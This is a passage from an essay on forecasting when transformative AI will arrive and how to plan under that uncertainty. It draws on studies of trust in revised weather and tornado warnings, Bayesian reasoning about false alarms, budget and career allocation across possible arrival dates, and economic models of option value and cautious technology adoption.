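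In *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, Burgeno and Joslyn (2020) gave people successive snowfall forecasts and asked them to decide whether to close schools. They varied whether the later forecast agreed with the earlier one and whether it turned out to be accurate. Changing the forecast reduced trust, but getting the snowfall wrong reduced it considerably more. They concluded that forecasters should not sacrifice accuracy to look consistent. In a second study, published in 2023, they found that changing the forecast increased trust, perhaps because it alerted people to the uncertainty.

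Revising a forecast therefore seems to reduce trust only slightly, at least for snow. Revising an AI forecast may reduce it more. The participants soon learned how much snow had fallen, so they could see whether the newer forecast was better. People who follow AI forecasts may wait years for an outcome, and until then they have to judge the forecasters mostly by the revision itself.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) studied false alarms in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*. Participants decided over a series of nights whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated brought a large penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. A decision aid recommended when to salt, and its false alarm rate differed between groups. People made worse decisions when that rate was very high or very low. Lowering it slightly did not significantly affect whether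 they followed the advice. Giving them a probability as well improved both their compliance and their decisions.

Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) analyses American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. It compares areas by the share of tornado warnings that no tornado followed, while allowing for other influences on casualties. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, a tornado could be expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more.

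This is the best evidence that false alarms can cost lives, but it does not show how. Areas with many false alarms may also differ from others in ways the analysis missed. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the south-eastern United States and found that a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter, and that residents did not know even roughly what the rate was.

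These percentages are weak evidence about AI. People in tornado country hear many warnings and see some of them come true, so accurate warnings can restore trust lost to false ones. Transformative AI will arrive once, if at all, so a forecaster whose date passes without it may get no second chance to be right in time. But someone who hears a tornado siren has only minutes to decide whether to trust it. A government has months to examine the reasoning behind an AI forecast, so it does not have to rely on the forecaster's reputation.

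### Surveys on AI dates and public concern

Forecast dates seem to have little effect on how people feel about AI, so changing them may do little damage. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people forecasts that put transformative AI as early as 2026 or as late as 2060. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that they surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. According to UC Merced (2025), the earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their own jobs but did not meaningfully change when they expected job losses or how much they supported government help.

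The small effect of a 34-year difference suggests that a revision of two or three years would have even less, but Menon and Zhang tested only how people react to a single date, not how they react when the same forecaster changes it. They also ran the survey two years before Mythos, when many respondents had less reason to take the early dates seriously.

The subject of a warning may matter more than its date. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. Campaigners can reasonably use this result, but forecasters should be careful with it. If they choose which risks to forecast by how well those risks move an audience, they strengthen the accusation that the forecasts are propaganda.

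### When false alarms should reduce trust

In Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Scott Alexander answers the many critics who argue that the next AI warning deserves less attention because nothing terrible happened after earlier ones. In his story, a doctor warns a patient that 100 mg of an experimental drug may not be safe, and the patient takes it without harm. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor had claimed only that some dose would kill and that nobody knew which.

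Alexander's numerical example is about the war in Ukraine. Under one theory, there is a 2% chance that Putin will use a nuclear weapon each time the West sends Ukraine a new type of weapon, and under the other there is no chance. Someone starts out thinking the theories are equally likely, and then the West sends three new types of weapon and Putin doesn't use a nuclear weapon. That outcome had a probability of 0.98³, or about 94%, under the first theory and 100% under the second, so the probability of the first theory should fall only from 50% to 48.5%.

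In general, if a warner gives a chance x each time and a sceptic gives none, the probability that the warner is right after n quiet outcomes, starting from 50%, is

(1 − x)ⁿ ÷ [1 + (1 − x)ⁿ]

| Chance the warner gave each time | After three quiet outcomes | After ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48.5% | 45% |
| 10% | 42% | 26% |
| 50% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.1% | Practically zero |

Alexander's reply works for the first row but not for the last, as he recognises. He imagines an alarmist who gives a 90% chance that the Republicans will end American democracy if they win an election. A listener who thinks this almost impossible, but considers the alarmist as likely to be right as they are, would start at 45%. After three Republican terms in which democracy survives, the listener's estimate should fall to 0.09%.

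How much trust a forecaster should lose when a year passes without the event therefore depends on what the forecaster said, and in practice on what people heard. Suppose 2028 ends without AI that matches top experts. Kokotajlo gave this AI a 27% chance of arriving by then. A reader who knew that, and who had been evenly split between him and a sceptic who gave it no chance, should lower their trust in him from 50% to 42%. A reader who started from the same split but had wrongly gathered from a headline that he was 90% sure would, by the same correct reasoning, lower it to 9%.

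Some AI forecasters have been that confident. Forethought quotes Dario Amodei as writing in February 2025 that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would arrive "almost certainly no later than 2030". Suppose this means 95%, and 2030 passes without such AI. Someone who had been evenly split on whether to trust Amodei's judgment about timelines should then drop to about 5%, and Alexander's argument would be no defence.

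Alexander's reply has a weakness even where the arithmetic favours it. It would take 109 quiet outcomes to lower confidence in the 2% warner from 50% to 10%, so someone can invent small risks for decades without being found out. Surviving many quiet years is then very weak evidence that a warner is reliable, and listeners have to judge the warner's reasons instead.

The drug example also assumes that the danger must come eventually and grows with each step. Alexander thinks this is true of AI, because it would be surprising if AI could never hack important systems or help terrorists. Mythos has since provided evidence for his view on hacking. Human extinction is different, because a critic can agree that AI will become more dangerous every year and still deny that the danger must end in catastrophe. For that critic, each year without a catastrophe is a little more evidence that people can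 manage the danger.

### How to announce a new date

The best-supported advice is to give probabilities. LeClerc and Joslyn's participants made better decisions with them, and in Burgeno and Joslyn's later experiment, probabilities reduced the loss of trust when a forecast proved inaccurate. But forecasters have to word them so that the uncertainty is hard to leave out of a headline. In November 2025 Kokotajlo summarised his view as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though", and a newspaper can easily cut everything after the comma. It would be harder to turn "about a one in four chance by the end of 2028" into a single date.

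None of these experiments tested whether explaining the reasons for a revision protects trust. The AI 2027 case suggests that forecasters should at least put the main reason first. Kokotajlo's short post that November began by saying that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario, and his critics understood the change that way. But in its breakdown a month later, the team attributed most of the delay to corrections and improvements to its model. Announcing that reason first may have been more embarrassing, but it would have given officials less reason to conclude that AI had stalled.

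An old forecast can raise trust in a forecaster as well as lower it. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Kokotajlo wrote an essay called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Collier (2026) went through it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* and called his predictions "frighteningly accurate". That accuracy is evidence of skill, but people are more likely to reread an old forecast if it did well, so a forecaster's full list of predictions deserves more weight than the best one.

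Ord advises people who work on AI risk to be less willing to say things that would discredit them if AI takes decades. If they took this advice too far, governments would get no clear warning if AI came soon. The AI 2027 team has instead risked its credibility on AI coming soon. It now forecasts that AI will probably replace human AI researchers in 2027, and it is much more confident about that year than it was in the earlier forecast that newspapers accused it of abandoning. If the new forecast is wrong, the team will deserve to lose more trust than it did the first time.

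## Should plans assume that AI will arrive early or late?

Forecasters who name an early date risk their reputations. People who plan around one can also lose money, years of their careers or public support for a good law. Planning around a late date has drawbacks too. Many people who work on AI risk give early arrival more weight than its probability alone would justify. They disagree about how much more, and some may give it too much.

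### Which mistake costs more?

The usual argument for assuming early arrival is that preparing too late is worse than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues describe both cases in their review for RAND. (Language models drafted most of the review, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it.) If transformative AI arrived in the early 2030s and nobody had prepared, companies might release dangerous systems without safeguards while governments struggled to write rules. If it arrived in 2050 instead, a government that had started preparing in the 2020s would have trained experts and built testing facilities years before it needed them, but it could still use them.

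It is also easier to slow down than to catch up. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney points out that planners who wrongly expect AI soon will have time to switch to slower plans, while those who wrongly expect it late may not have time to switch to faster ones. He makes an exception for work that takes years however urgent it becomes, such as building a research community. People who neglect that work because AI might come soon cannot make up the lost time later.

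The case against assuming early arrival rests largely on harms that are hard to see. Sarma and colleagues warn that premature rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, obstruct open-source developers and hinder defensive uses of AI. Money spent on a speculative danger also can't be spent on present ones. Nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued, so their loss is less obvious than a disaster that better preparation would have prevented.

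Sarma and colleagues also object that the argument can justify almost any precaution, because almost any expense looks small next to a catastrophe. The comparison should be with the part of the catastrophe that the precaution would prevent. Let p be the chance of early arrival, H the harm if it finds people unprepared, r the share of that harm a measure would prevent, and c the measure's cost, which people pay whenever AI arrives. The measure is worth taking if

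p × r × H > c

Suppose the harm is 100 times the cost of a measure. A measure that prevents a tenth of the harm is worth taking if the chance of early arrival is above 10%. One that prevents a hundredth would break even only if early arrival were certain. The formula leaves out the measure's effects if AI arrives late. Training experts could still bring a large benefit, while a badly written law could do further harm.

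### Policies that make sense only if AI comes soon

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the resulting dilemma in *Import AI 405* (2025), an issue of his newsletter. Until then, he had recommended only policies that he would not regret whenever AI arrived. They included independent testing of AI models, closer government monitoring of the economy, investment in chips and electricity, and better security at AI companies. But he had begun to worry that powerful AI might arrive in late 2026 or 2027, and he thought these policies would almost certainly not be enough if it did. He expected to regret stronger measures if it didn't:

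- Extreme security at AI companies would make their work harder to steal, but it would also slow progress and make life unpleasant for staff. The companies might later abandon it.
- Compulsory testing by outsiders before each release would add delay and could provoke a backlash, as SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, had done in 2024.
- Dramatic warnings about a particular misuse might persuade politicians, but if the misuse never happened, they would be less likely to listen next time. The warning might also give somebody the idea.

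Clark did not resolve the dilemma and called for a wider public discussion. His company would have borne much of the cost of the first two measures, which is a reason to treat his estimate of that cost with some caution.

Governments can ease the dilemma by splitting a policy into parts. A legislature could fund a testing laboratory now, which would be useful whenever transformative AI arrives, and decide later whether to make testing compulsory. Compulsory testing can become politically possible very quickly, as the White House's change of tone after Mythos showed. If no one is able to do the testing by then, the government won't be able to enforce the requirement.

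Sarma and colleagues suggest different assumptions for different policies. Security policy should assume the earlier of the plausible dates, because unneeded testing capacity does much less harm than a dangerous surprise. Support for research and training should continue at a steady pace whatever the forecast, since starting and stopping wastes money. Governments can wait until they see people losing their jobs before helping displaced workers, but passing the laws and setting up the programmes would take years. If they delay those preparations too, they are in effect betting that AI will arrive late or spread slowly.

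### Probability and leverage

A planner who thinks AI will probably arrive in the 2030s might still do more good by preparing for it to arrive in 2027. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates the probability of each arrival date from its leverage, which is how much good a given effort would do if AI arrived then. A date deserves more attention if it has a higher probability or higher leverage. The research note compares three dates by which AI might have fully automated AI research: the end of 2027, the end of 2035 and the end of 2045.

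Each person's work on the dangers of AI may have more leverage if AI arrives early, because fewer people would have worked on them. tlevin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, adds Ryan Greenblatt's argument that work preparing for early AI is easier to aim, since we probably know which companies, methods and politicians would be involved. tlevin gives preparing for AI before 2029 three times the leverage of preparing for AI from 2029 to 2036, and gives preparing for later AI a third of the leverage of that middle period. These multipliers come from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question, and tlevin warns that they may be totally wrong.

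Later arrival has advantages too. Forethought estimates that effective altruism, a movement whose members fund and carry out much AI safety work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. If that growth continued, the movement would have two to six times as many resources in 2035 as in 2027. Researchers would understand the problem better, and they might have more time to use AI systems of roughly human ability to help solve it. But governments and other funders would probably also be spending more, so each contribution from the movement would make less difference.

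Leverage also depends on how dangerous AI would be at each date. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely overall may believe that most of the risk comes from AI arriving unusually soon, and so focus on early arrival. Someone who thinks early arrival would almost certainly be disastrous has a reason to focus on later arrival, because effort is more likely to change the outcome if there is more time. Delaney lists both arguments. They are consistent, because effort matters most where the outcome is in doubt, but two people who agree about when AI will arrive could use them to justify opposite plans.

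Forethought also considers what would happen after people had avoided an AI takeover, meaning AI systems seizing control of the world. The benefit of working against takeover is

reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

and the second term may depend on the date. Two people, listed as Mia and Will, estimated it by multiplying four probabilities: that no tiny group seizes nearly all power, that no other catastrophe ruins the future, that enough people with good values have influence, and that they neither lock in mistakes nor fail to cooperate. Mia's figures were

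- for 2027: 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 = 0.21
- for 2035: 0.80 × 0.96 × 0.65 × 0.55 = 0.27

so the future would be worth about 30% more if AI research became fully automated by 2035 instead of 2027. Will's results were 0.044 and 0.068, a difference of about 50%. Both thought 2045 worse than 2035, mainly because authoritarian governments, especially China's, would probably have more influence by then. The main drawback of 2027 was a greater risk that a few people would seize power in the rush.

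The range of 30% to 50% only spans two people's rough judgements. Mia's value for 2027 is almost five times Will's, and they described several of the inputs as "illegible guesses". They also said they could easily have ranked the early date first if they had made the estimates on a different day. The numbers are much less reliable than the general point that comparing dates only by how much risk people could remove leaves out half of the calculation.

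On these figures, someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point if AI arrived in 2035 would need to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points if AI arrived in 2027 to do as much good. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well manage this and should focus on early arrival. Funders would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well in so little time, so Forethought advises them to aim closer to 2035. People trying to improve the future beyond avoiding takeover should probably aim for around 2045, because their work matters only if there is no takeover, which Forethought thinks is more likely if AI arrives later.

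An early arrival of AI can become more likely while people become less able to influence it. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI would probably replace human AI researchers in 2027, which makes the early date much more likely than most people thought in January. But by December 2026 that date is at most about a year away, so a project that needs two years would finish too late to affect it. A new organisation that responded to the forecast by planning entirely for 2027 might therefore be preparing for the future it could influence least.

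### Broad timelines

In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord thinks people should adopt broad timelines, spread over every credible date, rather than choose between short and long ones. One of his reasons is that well-informed people from different fields disagree, and nobody can be confident that their own view is the most accurate. The experts are also less certain than their reputations suggest. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped so much that Ord thinks simply combining them would be reasonable.

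Ord's own very wide distribution, with a median of 2038, covers the arrival of AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Combining experts' views protects him against one person's error, but not against an error they share. He published in March 2026, before the autumn's mathematical results, so someone who agreed with him then should probably expect AI somewhat sooner now. A distribution that wide can move several years earlier and still leave substantial probability on the 2040s.

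Ord advises planners to act on the whole distribution of possible arrival dates. Planning for a later arrival takes more than extending a plan for 2028, because the world may be very different by 2035. The United States will be two presidential terms further on. The leading AI companies may have gone bankrupt, China may have invaded Taiwan or overtaken the West in chips, and high unemployment may have made strict regulation popular. Ord suggests relying less on who is in power today and taking more interest in ideas that would fail now but might work later.

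Ord also defends slow projects. He thinks a book takes about five years to have a real effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at about one in five. A new book would therefore keep about 80% of the value it would have if he ignored AI. He had believed for some time that it was too late to write another. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after they account for AI.

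Both figures depend on his probabilities. Someone who gave a 60% chance to AI arriving within five years would expect the book to keep only 40% of its value, and might have urgent work with higher leverage. Ord also uses successful projects as his examples of slow work. He co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and it grew to more than 10,000 people in 17 years. He doesn't discuss organisations that never grew, though anyone deciding whether to start an organisation would need to consider them too.

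Ord recommends hedging against early arrival by putting somewhat more effort into it than its probability alone warrants. He thinks governments, academics and civil society do too little of this, but he worries that specialists in AI risk have gone beyond hedging and are betting on early arrival. He isn't sure, because nobody can see everything the field is working on. tlevin, whose numbers favour early arrival much more strongly, suspects the field's current allocation is roughly right.

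### Dividing a budget

A simple budget shows the difference between a hedge and a bet. Suppose a funder considers early, middle and late arrival, and believes that each doubling of spending on one of these futures adds the same amount of benefit. This is a logarithmic form of diminishing returns. The funder wants to maximise the sum, over the three futures, of

probability × leverage × log(spending)

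An extra pound spent on one future then adds that future's probability times its leverage, divided by what the funder already spends on it. If this figure were higher for one future than for another, the funder could do better by moving money from the second to the first. The best budget makes the figure equal for all three futures, so each future's share is proportional to its probability times its leverage.

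| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Leverage | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Probability × leverage | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Share of budget | 45% | 40% | 15% |

Early arrival gets 45% of the money with only a 30% probability, which is a hedge in Ord's sense. If the funder put 80% into it, that would be justified only if its leverage were above seven. Funders could use this calculation to test themselves: work out the leverage that their actual spending implies, then ask whether they believe it. (With tlevin's multipliers of 3, 1 and ⅓, the early share would be 64%.)

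Suppose new evidence moves ten percentage points of probability from early to middle arrival. The products become 0.30, 0.50 and 0.15, and dividing each by their total, 0.95, gives shares of about 32%, 53% and 16%. Middle arrival now gets the most money, but the funder still spends heavily on early arrival and can keep most projects going. Even leaving the old budget unchanged would do only as much harm as losing about 4% of the money, so a funder with returns like these does not need to reorganise every time forecasts change.

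The budget becomes much less stable if returns diminish more slowly. With the same probabilities and leverage, the best shares for early, middle and late arrival are as follows.

| Returns to spending | Before the revision | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling adds the same benefit | 45%, 40%, 15% | 32%, 53%, 16% |
| Four times the money doubles the benefit | 53%, 42%, 6% | 25%, 69%, 6% |
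| Twice the money doubles the benefit | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 100%, 0% |

In the last row, the next pound always achieves as much as the first, so the funder should put everything into the future with the highest product. A ten-point change in probability then redirects the entire budget. Returns can be constant like this when a donor is too small to exhaust the best opportunities. Another reason to concentrate spending is that some projects need a minimum size. Two half-built laboratories may be worth less than one that works.

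*The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal's critique of *AI 2027*, argues that even rough evidence about when AGI will arrive could decide which career path someone in AI governance should take. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might ally with the current administration or go into state politics at once, while someone who expects it in 30 years might build up expertise in industry or a federal institution. A person who tries to do a bit of both may do both badly. This is persuasive about one person's career, but different people in the field can follow different paths.

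### One career and a whole field

A person usually cannot divide a career among plans in proportion to the probability of each AGI date, so *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* offers an exercise for choosing one. Readers write down how likely they think AGI is in 2027, 2032 and 2042, what they would do if they were certain of each date, and how much each plan would reduce the risk of catastrophe. They then multiply each plan's effect by the probability of its date and follow the plan with the highest result. The post is partly a response to newcomers who drop everything for urgent research they may not yet have the skills to do well.

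A weakness of the exercise is that it counts each plan's benefits only in the future the plan was designed for. Urgent safety research may remain useful if AI comes late, since it trains people who can move on to other problems, but a doctorate that ends in 2032 won't help if AI arrives in 2027. Someone doing the exercise could correct this by estimating what each plan would achieve at all three dates.

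If everyone did the exercise without considering what others were doing, the field could end up making a bet that nobody intended. With the probabilities and leverage in the budget example, each person would choose early arrival, because 0.45 is the highest product. Suppose that as a result the field had 70% of its people working on early arrival, 20% on middle and 10% on late. Under logarithmic returns, the value of one more person is proportional to 0.45 ÷ 70 for early, 0.40 ÷ 20 for middle and 0.15 ÷ 10 for late. A newcomer would do about three times as much good by choosing middle arrival as by choosing early. (Someone who has already included the shortage of people in their leverage figures should not count it again here.)

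People with the same forecast should therefore often do different things. Delaney thinks those already working at leading AI companies or in important government jobs should focus more on very early arrival, and school students on later dates. Funders are better placed than individuals to see which work has too few people and to pay for it.

tlevin works through the case of someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make them 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036, after which it would make no difference. With a single date for transformative AI, the end of 2033, the choice is a tie: seven years at normal effectiveness equals five years at 1.4 times.

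tlevin then replaces the date with estimates of when people will make the decisions that matter most for AI, many of which may come before or after any particular technical milestone. Greenblatt supplied these estimates, and tlevin multiplied them by leverage and scaled the results to total 100%.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
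| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | ⅓ | 13% |

Without leverage, starting work immediately scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 for the years up to 2036, while taking the degree first scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63. With leverage, starting immediately scores higher, at 87 compared with about 60 for the degree.

Enrolling is the better choice only if leverage before 2029 is below 1.2. tlevin puts it at 3, so the conclusion would hold even if the true figure were half that. But a student convinced by Forethought's arguments for later dates could reasonably choose a number below 1.2 and enrol. That student could have the same timelines as one who doesn't enrol, so comparing what each could accomplish in the next two years would do more to settle their disagreement than arguing about whether AGI will come in 2030 or 2033.

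### Actions that backfire

titotal ended *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025) with advice for people who were basing life decisions on the scenario. They should look for plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty about AI, and avoid actions that "could blow up in your face" if they turned out to be badly wrong. Two days later, Lifland replied in the comments that he basically agreed, at least about timelines. He considered late arrival plausible and, with some exceptions, did not want people to do things that would go badly wrong if it happened.

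Lifland also pointed out that titotal had not said how likely AGI was by 2030. He thought it was hard to follow the advice without at least a vague idea of how likely each future was. The objection is fair, because almost any serious choice backfires in some future. A student deciding whether to leave university, for example, could make a mistake either way, depending on whether AI takes two years or 30. Some planning methods rely less on probabilities, but planners who use them still have to decide which futures to take seriously.

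titotal's advice is most useful when one mistake is much worse than the other. Someone who stops saving for retirement because AI will soon transform the economy could be poor for decades if it doesn't. Someone who keeps saving and turns out not to need the money has lost some holidays. Rough probabilities are enough to choose between those two.

*The practical value of flawed models* lists decisions that people made partly because of *AI 2027*. Some had moved into AI safety, some were spending less to save money, and some had put off saving so they could donate. Others had delayed having children, starting a doctorate or buying a house. The post defends all of these as reasonable hedges that do no irreversible damage, but this understates the risk of delaying children. A couple who wait may find that they no longer can have them, whereas a doctorate will usually still be available in three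 years.

Some large decisions are easy to reverse. tlevin is on a four-year leave of absence from a master's degree and will probably not return to it, but taking leave kept the choice open. A student who can take leave on the same terms risks far less by acting on a forecast of early AI than one who has to give up their place.

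## When is it better to wait for more evidence?

A student who takes a leave of absence instead of dropping out can return if transformative AI doesn't arrive as early as forecast. Economists call the gain from keeping a choice open "option value", and they have worked out when it is large enough to justify waiting.

### What waiting is worth

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied this question in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of wilderness that could be developed. If developers leave it alone this year, they can still build next year, but once they build, nobody can get the wilderness back. Arrow and Fisher showed that if people expect to learn more about the costs and benefits, building now is worthwhile only if its expected advantage is large enough to make up for the lost chance to learn first. Claude Henry published a similar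 result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* and called it the irreversibility effect.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In their best-known example, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will go to either $300 or $100, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected sales are worth $2,200 today, so building now brings an expected profit of $600. That looks like a good investment, but the company could wait a year and build only if the price rises:

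expected profit from waiting = 0.5 × ($3,300 − $1,600) ÷ 1.1 = $773

Waiting is worth $173 more than building at once, even though the company gives up the first year's sale. But this is true only if the company can't resell the factory. If it could get its $1,600 back whenever the price fell, building at once would be worth $827 and there would be no reason to wait.

Waiting is also pointless if no evidence is coming or if the evidence could not change the decision. A company that would build the factory at either price gains nothing by waiting to learn the price.

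### Irreversible steps on both sides

The company in this example loses only a year's sales by waiting. Governments deciding what to do about AI risk losing more, because companies continue to release AI models while officials study them.

Some of those releases are permanent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can recall an open-weight model, one whose developer lets anyone download the numbers that determine its behaviour. Investment is also hard to undo. A company that has spent billions on data centres has a strong reason to fight any rule that would leave them idle.

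Regulation can also be hard to undo. Some governments apply their strictest rules only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Bengio and colleagues explain that developers can now make a model more capable by giving it more computing power when it answers questions, which may make such thresholds less effective. A legislature could change the threshold, but major laws usually take years to pass, and by then officials and auditors may have built their work around the old one. Even the prospect of regulation can have an effect. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of liability law.

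Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published by the United Nations in July 2026, puts more emphasis on the danger of waiting and warns that clear evidence may come too late to use. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, advised "do not wait" when he launched the report, according to UN News (2026).

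That advice is too general to follow, since a government can regulate some things now and others later. It needs a way to tell which measures can wait.

### A worked example

Suppose a danger has a 30% chance of being real. If it is real and nobody acts, it will cause a loss of 100. A safeguard that costs 10 would prevent that loss completely. In two years, evidence will settle whether the danger is real.

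Installing the safeguard now costs 10. A government that waits will pay for it only if the danger proves real, but by then it will prevent only part of the loss. The expected cost of waiting is

probability of danger × (cost of safeguard + loss that the late response fails to prevent)

| Plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Install the safeguard now | 10 |
| Wait, with a late response that prevents half the loss | 0.3 × (10 + 50) = 18 |
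| Wait, with a late response that prevents 90% of the loss | 0.3 × (10 + 10) = 6 |
| Spend 2 on preparation that raises the late response from 50% to 90%, then wait | 2 + 6 = 8 |

Waiting is better if the late response would prevent more than about 77% of the loss. In this example, the effectiveness of a late response matters just as much as the probability of danger, which people often argue about when they disagree over whether to regulate AI now. Someone who thinks a late response would prevent 90% of the loss should act now only if the danger is more than 50% likely, but that threshold falls to about 17% for someone who thinks it would prevent only half.

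A government that isn't ready to respond late should prepare to do so, which costs less than installing the safeguard now or waiting without preparing. Preparing would be worthwhile at any cost below 4. For AI, it could mean training inspectors or drafting emergency powers.

The example also gives the value of information, which is the most the government should pay to learn whether the danger is real. If it could find out today, it would buy the safeguard only 30% of the time, at an expected cost of 3. If it can't find out, and a late response would prevent only half the loss, the better of acting and waiting costs 10. A perfect test would therefore be worth up to 7.

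Larry Epstein showed in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980) that the prospect of better information can favour either more caution or less, depending on how costs and benefits change with the decision. Arrow, Fisher and Henry's argument for caution therefore does not extend to every case where people expect to learn more. In the safeguard example, the prospect of evidence favours less caution. If no evidence were ever coming, the government would install the safeguard immediately, paying 10 to avoid an expected loss of 30. If evidence is coming and a late response would work well, it can do without the safeguard for two years.

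### If time alone brings evidence

Economists have built several models of how quickly people should adopt a technology that may turn out to be dangerous. They reach different answers mainly because they make different assumptions about where the evidence comes from.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that evidence about a new technology comes with time, however much people use it. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology has a 20% chance of leading to a disaster, which would strike after 20 years on average. If the disaster strikes, half of the sectors using the new technology will be unable to switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest schools as a real example of such a sector, because teachers may be unable to get rid of language models even if the models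 prove to harm learning.

A sector should switch when

extra output this year > chance of being trapped this year × loss from being trapped

The chance of a disaster in the first year is 20% × 5%, or 1%, so the chance of being trapped by one is 0.5%. The expected loss is still large because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage continues forever and grows with the technology's power. For a sector in the middle of their range of damage, the loss is about 193 times the sector's current annual output if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year. The expected loss from using the technology for one year is therefore almost a full year's output, and at first it produces no more than the old one.

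Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one is coming. An initial estimate of 20% falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. On these figures, the best plan takes about 40 years to bring the technology into every sector. Private companies would move faster because they don't pay for all the damage they cause, and they might start with the most dangerous uses. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government could improve on this by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the estimated risk has fallen.

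Their most surprising result is that a more promising technology should spread more slowly. If the technology grows by 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, full adoption takes almost 60 years. This is because a technology that improves faster can do more damage once people are stuck with it, while a short delay gives up little compared with the large benefits still to come.

The logic is sound, but the figure of 60 years depends heavily on the values assumed. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future by 4% a year, so damage that grows by 3.8% a year hardly shrinks in present value, however far away it is. At that growth rate, the loss to the same middle sector rises from 193 times its annual output to 1,050 times. A planner who thought people would find a way out of the trap within a few decades would get a much smaller loss and a faster schedule. Acemoglu and Lensman say the right values are hugely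 uncertain.

### If people learn by using it

Gans assumes the opposite, that harm shows up only when people use the technology, and that they are more likely to notice it the more they use it. He divides time into two periods. Suppose that full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, but there is a 30% chance that AI is harmful, in which case full use causes damage of 4. Full use in the first period then has an expected value of 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2, but it also reveals whether AI is harmful. If people can stop using it when it is, they have a 70% chance of continuing safely and gaining 1 in the second period, which brings the total expected value to 0.5.

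The best amount of use in the first period changes if people cannot stop. With the same benefit and damage, and ignoring interest, Gans's assumptions give these results.

| Chance that AI is harmful | Best first-period use if people can stop | Best first-period use if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Full | 67% |
| 26% | Full | 47% |
| 30% | Full | None |
| 45% | None | None |

It can be worth trying something that people expect to be harmful on average if they can stop later, because trying it is how they learn whether it is harmful. Even an optimist should hold back if stopping is impossible, although at 26% a limited trial is still better than no trial.

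Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model helps people make a biological weapon, so it makes sense to finish those tests before release. But they can't learn from such tests how ten years of using chatbots will affect children. To find out, a school system has to let some pupils use them, and it should start with few enough that it can still stop. Gans is mostly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. His case for learning through use is much weaker for a disaster after which nobody could apply what was learned.

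### Speed limits and pauses

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. They consider a company that knows more about its technology than the regulator does, and that cares too little about harm to others or gains too much from success. The company can expand the technology but cannot shrink it. They ask which rule would give the public the best worst-case result, whatever the company knows and however reckless it is.

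Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution is a limit on how far a company can expand the technology in each period, which the regulator raises as evidence arrives. The company may expand more slowly than the limit allows. They prove that the public is no worse off when it does, because if a company that underrates the danger still prefers to hold back, the public would want it to hold back too. They also prove that this is the only rule that both has this guarantee and gives the regulator no reason to abandon it later. The second property is useful because companies tend to ignore limits that they expect a government to drop.

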